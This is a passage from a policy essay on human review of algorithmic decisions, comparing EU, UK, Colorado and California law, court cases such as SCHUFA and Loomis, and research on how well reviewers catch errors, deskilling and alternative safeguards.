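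A human-review requirement meant to slow decisions down can work even if the reviewer never corrects an error, so the share of errors she catches would be the wrong measure of its success. Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers rarely say what the person in the loop is supposed to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether a requirement has worked.

### Review after the decision

Reviewing a decision after it is made works particularly well for letting people contest it. A judge who hears an offender's appeal knows what she objects to, which a judge checking the sentence in advance may not.

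Human review on appeal can also provide individual justice, but only if the reviewer decides the case from scratch. If she only checks that the model worked as intended, nobody has judged the case on its merits. People who never appeal get no individual judgment, and they may be the ones who least understand what happened to them.

Someone who reviews an algorithm's decision after it is made can give her own reasons for upholding it and take responsibility for it. That is probably soon enough for a tax bill, but by the time she reviews a prison sentence, the state has already begun to punish someone for reasons that no judge had considered.

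Role-reversibility is the hardest of the four reasons to satisfy with a human review after the decision. If only a fellow citizen may condemn someone, a later hearing does not change the fact that a machine condemned her first. A court could suspend every sentence until a judge had reviewed it, but the model's sentence would then be only a proposal, and the review would come before the decision.

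Review after the decision can also come too late. An offender who gets three months in prison and waits four months for a hearing will have served her whole sentence before a judge reads the record. By contrast, if the tax software was wrong, the taxpayer can get her $200 back with interest.

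## When the law treats advice as the decision

Lawmakers have had to decide what counts as a human decision, even though they have not settled when people are owed one. Many laws impose duties, such as explaining a decision or hearing a challenge to it, when a machine makes or strongly influences the decision. An employer or a bank can avoid those duties if a person made the decision, so the protection these laws give depends heavily on what that person must do for the decision to count as human.

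### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble cites automatic refusals of online credit applications and recruiting without human intervention as examples of such decisions.

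Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. On a literal reading, it stops applying as soon as a person signs, so an employer could take away an applicant's right to contest a rejection by having someone approve it without reviewing it. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they finalized in 2018. Under the guidelines, a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying the output without any actual influence on the result is not enough.

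The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so it applied Article 22.

Another way around the article is to split the decision between two organizations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. After receiving a score from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to an applicant whom the EU's Court of Justice calls OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

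In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It ruled this way partly because, if only the lender's action counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a score it did not understand, while SCHUFA, which understood it, would owe OQ no explanation under these rules.

"Draws strongly" is close to the idea of an output's weight, but the court did not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. That alone does not prove the score was decisive, because a lender might have refused many of the same people over their income or debts.

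Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Since 5 February 2026, organizations there have been free to automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in a new Article 22C. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

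The British test is also worded differently, treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The law's own text therefore rules out counting a signature from someone who hasn't read what they are signing, whereas the EU relies on guidelines and courts to rule this out. But the British law does not define "meaningful" and lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify.

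### A score that a judge may consider

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use risk scores in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine the tool's secret formula and that using it meant judging him by what other people had done.

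The court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not treat it as determinative. They must not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must also carry written warnings, for example that the scores are based on data about groups.

It is hard to see what a judge could achieve by considering a score under these limits. The trial judge had said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, and if so, the score had no effect on it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did list some legitimate uses, but one of them was finding low-risk offenders whom a judge could divert from prison, and diverting them is a decision about whether to imprison someone.

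The judge's assurance is also hard to check. Because of anchoring, he may sincerely cite independent reasons that he would have found less persuasive if the score had been low.

### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the act classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses eligibility for public benefits. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, an employer that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

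For most systems, these rules apply regardless of how much the output influenced a particular decision. Software that profiles job applicants is high-risk whether the hiring manager follows it or ignores it, so an employer cannot avoid the act by having a person sign off on the decision. But an overseer may have every power that Article 14 requires and never use any of them.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, benefits and similar uses.

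### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone furthest in treating advice as part of the decision. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

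An employer's duties to an applicant it rejects depend on how much the output influenced the decision. The law does not require a person to approve anything beforehand. Within 30 days, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), give the example of telling an applicant that a software score counted equally with her interviewers' scores. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

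Nobody can observe what a hiring manager would have decided without the software, so it would be hard to prove that an output affected one particular rejection. The state's rules get around this by presuming influence and leaving the employer to show otherwise. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions for comment. In both, the state would presume influence if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it, and it was consistent with the outcome. They differed on what would count as a minimal factor:

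- Under the first, only an output with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect would be minimal. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the manager had recorded her own judgment before she could see the output.
- Under the second, an output could be minimal if other information played a significantly larger role. An employer would have to show that a manager with the necessary knowledge and authority had independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

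The department chose the second, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw welcomed that choice but objected to presuming that an output influenced a decision because the two agree, which he said "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". His objection is reasonable, since a careful manager will usually agree with a good model even if she gives its output no weight.

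Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting consultant's account that quotes them, reports that the state presumes influence when an employer reviews a score, ranking or recommendation "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut this, the employer can offer evidence about the person who decided:

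- She independently reviewed substantial information other than the output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority and the expertise to reach her own conclusion.
- She made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The state still presumes that the scores influenced her, because she saw them while deciding. Her employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of her review. If she instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

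In practice, the presumption works largely as a duty to keep records. An employer whose manager spent an hour with each candidate but wrote nothing down may find the presumption as hard to rebut as one whose manager spent ten seconds.

### Human review after a rejection in Colorado

An applicant who asks for more information about the software must receive it within 15 days, according to Staney. If she asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to complete the review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the rules also set out when a company may decline to review a decision.

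The signed statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw's argument that the statute requires only training and override authority omits these further duties.

Staney adds that AI "may not assist" in the review. This stops an employer from answering a complaint about one model with the opinion of another. It does less to prevent anchoring, since a reviewer who has to understand the original output will probably know what it was. The ban may also rule out help that could improve reviews, such as the accuracy ratings from other language models in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Banning only AI recommendations during the review would prevent most of the same abuse and still let a reviewer use software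 to find a contradiction in a long file.

The law also excludes tools used solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review. Employers therefore don't have to send disclosures about trivial software, but a summary can determine the outcome as surely as a score can. Suppose a bookkeeper's application mentions ten years of experience under a previous surname, and the summary omits it. A manager who reads only the summary will reject the bookkeeper without seeing a recommendation, and is less likely to notice the problem than if the software had displayed a low score beside the full application.

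It is uncertain when any of this will bind employers. Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, and that a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sued in April 2026 over the Colorado law that this one replaces, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

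Even without the suspension, enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### California's corroboration duty

California has two separate tests. The first is in privacy regulations that apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A California employer with such a reviewer is outside these regulations, whereas a Colorado employer would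 only have evidence against a presumption.

The second test is in SB 947, which concerns workers whom an employer wants to discipline or dismiss. The governor approved the bill on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) described it as the first law of its kind in the United States. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a legal summary written before the governor signed the bill, gives the law's starting date as 1 July 2027.

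SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must notify the worker. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that workers gain access to data in those cases.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have let the reviewer corroborate the system's conclusion with supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own output, peer reviews or witness interviews. If she could not corroborate the conclusion, or found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer could not have used it against the worker.

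A corroboration duty requires evidence beyond the software's output, even if the reviewer was free to disagree with that output. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for theft because stock went missing during his shifts. A manager with full authority to override the software might find the flag plausible and fire him. Under a corroboration duty, she couldn't act on the flag without something else that points to theft, such as a witness.

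### One rejected applicant under each test

Suppose a company's software gives a job applicant 41 points out of 100, and the company rejects her. The rejection could happen in three ways. The software might automatically reject everyone below 50. A hiring manager might see the score and click "reject" without opening the application. Or the manager might see the score but also read the applicant's work samples and interview her before rejecting her.

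| Test | Automatic rejection | Click without reading | Full review with the score visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Covered if a court finds the click symbolic | Not covered |
| *SCHUFA*, if another firm supplies the score | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the manager draws strongly on the score |
| UK rules | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| *Loomis*, applied by analogy | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, with independent reasons |
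| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight duties apply | Oversight duties apply | Oversight duties apply |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Presumed covered, but the company can rebut this |
| California privacy regulations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 947, if this were a dismissal | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, with corroboration if the score was the main basis |

The tests give largely the same result for the first two rejections, but the requirements for covered decisions vary. In the EU, the company would need one of the GDPR's exceptions to reject her automatically, while in Britain and Colorado it could do so if it provided the safeguards. In California, Zweifel-Keegan notes, a business does not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses a system only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the system works without unlawful discrimination.

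They differ on the third rejection. Suppose two managers each read the work samples and interview the applicant. One would have rejected her whatever her score. The other had doubts but would have hired her if the screen had shown 80. The score settled the outcome only in the second case, but the two files look the same. The GDPR, the British rules and California's privacy regulations would probably treat both as human decisions, and in Colorado the company could probably rebut the presumption in both.

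Only Colorado's statutory definition, which requires the output to affect the outcome, distinguishes between these managers. Detecting the difference requires many cases. A large employer could randomly vary which of two models' scores its managers see, as Lee and colleagues did in university admissions, to show that scores rarely change its managers' decisions. This would be better evidence than a log of how long they spent on each file. It still could not establish with certainty whether a score changed the decision about a particular applicant, and it is unclear whether Colorado's attorney general would accept it.

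### Rubber-stamping and overrides for show

A legal test also changes how people behave, because employers have a reason to find the easiest way to fall outside it. If "solely" is read literally, the easiest way is to have a person rubber-stamp the algorithm's output. Even the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches would have counted as human decision-makers. The European guidelines reject this reading, but an applicant can seldom tell how long anyone spent on her file. Employers are also most tempted to rubber-stamp where the law forbids automated decisions outright. An employer in Britain has less reason to pretend that a person decided, because it can admit that the decision was automated and offer an appeal.

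If regulators measure a reviewer's influence on results by counting overrides, they can encourage unwarranted ones. An employer might tell its managers to reverse a few decisions so that they look independent, and if the model is usually right, most of those reversals will be mistakes. *SCHUFA* creates a milder form of this risk, since a lender could depart from a few scores to show that it does not draw strongly on them.

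Colorado's rules are better protected against rubber-stamping, because a manager who looked only at the score has no review to document. But the rules also accept disagreement with the output as evidence. This is reasonable for a single decision, since a manager who rejects someone the software recommended was plainly not following it. It also creates an odd incentive, because Colorado's disclosure and review duties arise only when someone loses out. An override therefore helps the employer avoid those duties only when the manager turns down someone the software favored, not when the manager hires someone it rated badly.

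Companies probably have only a weak incentive to reject good candidates just to show independent judgment if each override counts only for that decision, because keeping notes of a real review is easier. The incentive would be much stronger if the state accepted a general record of overrides as proof that a company's managers think for themselves.

The rules are less useful for telling a good review from a bad one. The physicians in Pakistan who followed planted errors would have met most of Colorado's conditions for independent review, since they had the expertise, authority, evidence and time. The version the department passed over handled this better, at least for employers that chose to use it, because it expressly recognized a judgment the manager had recorded before seeing the output. A manager who has already written down her decision gains nothing by approving the output without thinking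 or by disagreeing with it afterward.

Under *Loomis*, a judge who agrees with a score only has to state other grounds for the sentence, so he has no reason to override the score for show. Those grounds are easy to find, because a criminal file nearly always contains something that supports a severe sentence. The rule therefore offers little protection against a judge who defers to the score and explains himself afterward. The duties in Article 14 of the AI Act are the same however the overseer behaves, so they don't reward overriding for show or deferring and explaining afterward, but an employer also gets little credit for an overseer who does the job well.

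SB 947 also avoids rewarding pointless overrides, because a reviewer shows that she has done her job by producing evidence, and that evidence can support the software's recommendation. But she may look only for evidence that supports it. A manager who has to corroborate a recommendation to dismiss an employee may search the employee's file for complaints and ignore the praise.

A reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as unproductive because a faulty scanner missed a third of the parcels he handled. His supervisor, who sees the same figures every week, has already given him a poor evaluation. The reviewer may take the evaluation as confirmation of the flag, even though both depend on the scanner. Watching him work for an hour would give her evidence that doesn't depend on it.

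## What makes human review work, and what can be used instead

Lawmakers who require human review usually assume that a reviewer with enough time, evidence and authority can do the job. Green (2022) checked that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, and compared what they require of people with research on what people can do.

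Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern risk scores used in American criminal justice and child protection. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must understand how the algorithm works, be free to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

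### Two charges against oversight policies

Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions rarely apply, because a person usually already makes the final decision in courts and child protection, and an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged about three times as many matches correct as actually were. On meaningful input, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Seeing an output may also change a reviewer's priorities. In simulated cases, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

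His second criticism is that promising oversight makes it easier to adopt bad tools. An agency can praise an algorithm for outperforming its staff, then answer complaints by pointing to the staff who check it. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm just a "second opinion".

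Blame then falls on the people closest to the decision. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

### Approval before use

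Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that agencies justify a high-stakes algorithm before they use it, in two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It asks whether any safeguard could make this use acceptable, which Green doubts for police facial recognition. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

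| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also produce evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests first testing laypeople in a laboratory, because this is quick, then testing the practitioners who will use the tool, and finally tracking overrides after launch.

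In the second stage, the agency must publish its report and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on how they would use the technology, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval.

### How well the charges hold up

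Green wrote before today's language models existed, but much of the later evidence supports his first criticism. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors despite 20 hours of training.

The charge is too broad, though. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's call screeners overrode many wrong scores. Judges in Dane County did better than their algorithm in a later trial. Both groups could use evidence that the algorithms lacked or had received with errors.

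Green argues that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. That is good advice when a bail score omits officers' notes, but it works less well for facts that someone has to ask about, such as the claimant's unsafe workplace. In those cases, the agency could keep the model and have a clerk ask.

The second charge is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools agencies would have rejected without the promise of review. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar accusation in *Humanwashing*, comparing loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They offer arguments rather than new data, but they usefully suggest asking anyone who uses the phrase what effect the human has and what the evidence for it is.

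Requiring public approval can also do harm by delaying a system that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month, its clerks get 8 percent wrong, and a new system would get 4 percent wrong. A six-month approval process would leave 2,400 people with wrong decisions that the system would have avoided. In Michigan, however, six months of scrutiny would have been well worth the delay if it had stopped MIDAS.

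Approval also has to stay current as the model changes. In the fact-checking experiment, the estimates suggested that human review of every statement, which helped slightly, would do harm with a newer model. An agency could ask the public to approve a purpose, a maximum error rate and a test, then repeat only the test for each new version.

### Conditions for effective review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over herself (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, likewise wrote in a June 2026 consultation report that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

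In practice, an agency can look for five conditions. Each has a measurable sign, and each sign can mislead:

| Condition | Measurable sign | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the output | How often the reviewer obtains a relevant fact the model did not have | The fact may repeat the model's evidence in another form |
| Time | Minutes per case, compared with the time it takes to read the file | An open file may go unread, and easy cases need little time |
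| Competence | Accuracy on cases with known answers, without the output | Someone who decides well alone may still defer to an output |
| Authority to disagree | How often managers reverse or penalize overrides | A count of zero may mean that nobody dares to override |
| Feedback | The share of decisions whose results the reviewer learns | The results she hears about may be unrepresentative |

Unrepresentative feedback can make a reviewer's decisions worse. A clerk who learns of her mistakes only through appeals will hear about wrongful denials but never about wrongful payments. She may then become more lenient even if she was already too lenient.

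The FSB recommends tracking overrides and investigating staff who approve everything. Investigating them is sensible, although a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. The FSB also suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight, which an institution can do only if it knows which of their decisions were right.

### Measuring what reviewers catch and spoil

A more direct approach is to estimate how often a reviewer catches the model's errors and how often she overrides its correct outputs. Together, these rates determine how often the model must be wrong for her review to reduce errors.

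The agency can test a clerk's review by planting errors. Suppose it slips closed claims whose right answers it has established into her queue, 100 with a wrong recommendation and 100 with a right one. She corrects 45 of the wrong recommendations and changes 3 of the right ones. Her catch rate is about 45 percent, give or take 10 points. Her false override rate appears to be 3 percent, but with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Her review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than 1.4 percent of the time at the low end of that range, or more than 16 percent at the high end.

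If she instead changed 30 of 1,000 correct recommendations, that break-even point would be between about 4 and 9 percent. The agency should therefore include many more correct recommendations than wrong ones in the test. This also makes it more realistic, since people tend to miss more errors when they are rare.

Testing with planted errors can make a good reviewer look worse than she is. If she is good at catching errors by phoning employers, she can't use that skill when the test case is a closed claim. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. The agency must stop any planted decision from taking effect.

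Blind second readings avoid some of these problems because they use live claims. A second clerk decides a random sample without seeing the model's output or the first clerk's decision. A disagreement does not show which clerk is wrong. Suppose both clerks decide the same 1,000 claims, the first gets 2 percent wrong and the second 5 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 68 claims, and the first clerk will be right on about 49 of those.

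Someone therefore has to investigate the disagreements, and should also investigate some of the agreements, because two clerks with the same incomplete file can make the same mistake. The agency can then calculate both rates by comparing the model's recommendations and the first clerk's decisions with the right answers.

An agency can measure the overall effect of review, including delay, by picking claims at random for review, automating the others, and investigating a sample from each group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 8 to 5.84 percent, as in the earlier example of a clerk's review, it would need to investigate about 2,200 claims per group. To detect the fall from 4 to 3.92 percent, it would need about 930,000. A benefit that small is unlikely to justify reviewing every claim. Where the law forbids automation, the agency can still randomize how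 clerks review claims, for example whether they see the output before or after recording their own decision.

### Loss of skill

Early measurements may not stay accurate, because people who regularly work with a model may get worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

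In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among patients they examined without AI. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups of doctors, so something besides the use of AI may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so it is unclear how much the drop harmed patients. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that the doctors had practiced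 for decades. They may have become used to waiting for the AI's marks, a habit that could be easier to reverse.

In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they called for trials. Longer follow-up of AI-assisted colonoscopy elsewhere has found no evidence of deskilling, so the question remains open.

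A hospital that relies on doctors to find what the AI misses needs them to keep their unaided skill, even if AI improves detection overall. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) raised the possible response that losing this skill hardly matters if doctors with AI find more cancers. Trials do suggest a benefit, since AI raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points across 20 trials. At a benefits agency, blind second readings could help clerks maintain their own unaided skill by giving them regular practice at deciding claims without the model.

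### Reviewing as a job

Checking many outputs can also be unpleasant. Faas and colleagues asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the system's particular weaknesses and checking borderline grades.

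In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. A new filter let tutors choose which conversations to focus on, which made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether the work mattered.

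Both studies were small and mainly concerned how people experienced the work, so they do not establish that bored reviewers catch fewer errors. They suggest that an agency should show reviewers what their corrections changed. Improving the review screen will not achieve this if nobody acts on the corrections.

### Alternatives to reviewing every case

Other safeguards find different errors:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
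|---|---|---|
| Sampled audits | Common errors, including wrongful payments | Rare errors, and most individual mistakes |
| Post-decision review on request | Errors that the person affected notices and contests | Wrongful payments, and wrongful denials that nobody appeals |
| Testing before use | Faults present from the start | Rare faults, and problems that arise later |
| Senior accountability | Nothing directly, but it gives a manager a reason to look | Errors that nobody measures |
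| Not using the tool | All of the tool's errors | Errors that people make without it |

Testing can reveal faults that a reviewer would struggle to see in a single case. The FSB describes a large bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business. The bank postponed the model after finding that it did not consistently beat the existing one and that its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. But testing can miss rare errors. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 test cases could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent.

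Appeals can correct an individual mistake, but Green points out that they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal its batch denials.

Appeals are also a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. Suppose an agency denies 10,000 claims, 500 people appeal and 400 of them win, a success rate of 80 percent. The system might have wrongly denied 500 people, of whom 400 appealed, or 5,000 people, of whom only 400 appealed. In either case, the other 100 appeals came from people it had rightly denied. The share of denials that were wrong would be 5 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

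To tell them apart, the agency needs to investigate a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If 10 of 200 were wrong, it could estimate that about 475 of the 9,500 were wrong. Adding the 400 successful appeals gives roughly 875 wrongful denials, or about 9 percent. This estimate still assumes that the appeals were decided correctly and that claimants did not win because their circumstances had changed.

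### Accountability for the whole system

Financial regulators have begun to put more weight on the accountability of the people in charge. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May 2026 that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) had already recorded members' concern that keeping a human in the loop would become harder as firms adopted AI agents. In her June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's Sarah Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic" and that finance may need new accountability frameworks.

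Their argument is strongest for agents that trade or make payments faster than anyone could check. It is weaker for a disputed resignation, which already takes weeks and may depend on a phone call. But senior accountability also has an advantage at a benefits agency, because a director, unlike a clerk, can change the threshold, hire more clerks or withdraw the model.

Accountability can also discourage a director from looking for errors, since she may face blame for the ones she finds. An agency could reduce this risk by having independent staff run the audits and publish the results, so that she answers for the error rate whether or not there is a scandal.

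Withdrawing a tool makes sense when people would do better without it, or when no level of accuracy would make its use acceptable. Otherwise, the agency may replace the model's errors with a larger number of human errors. An agency that withdraws a model also needs staff who can still decide claims unaided, which is another reason to have them practice while the model is in use.
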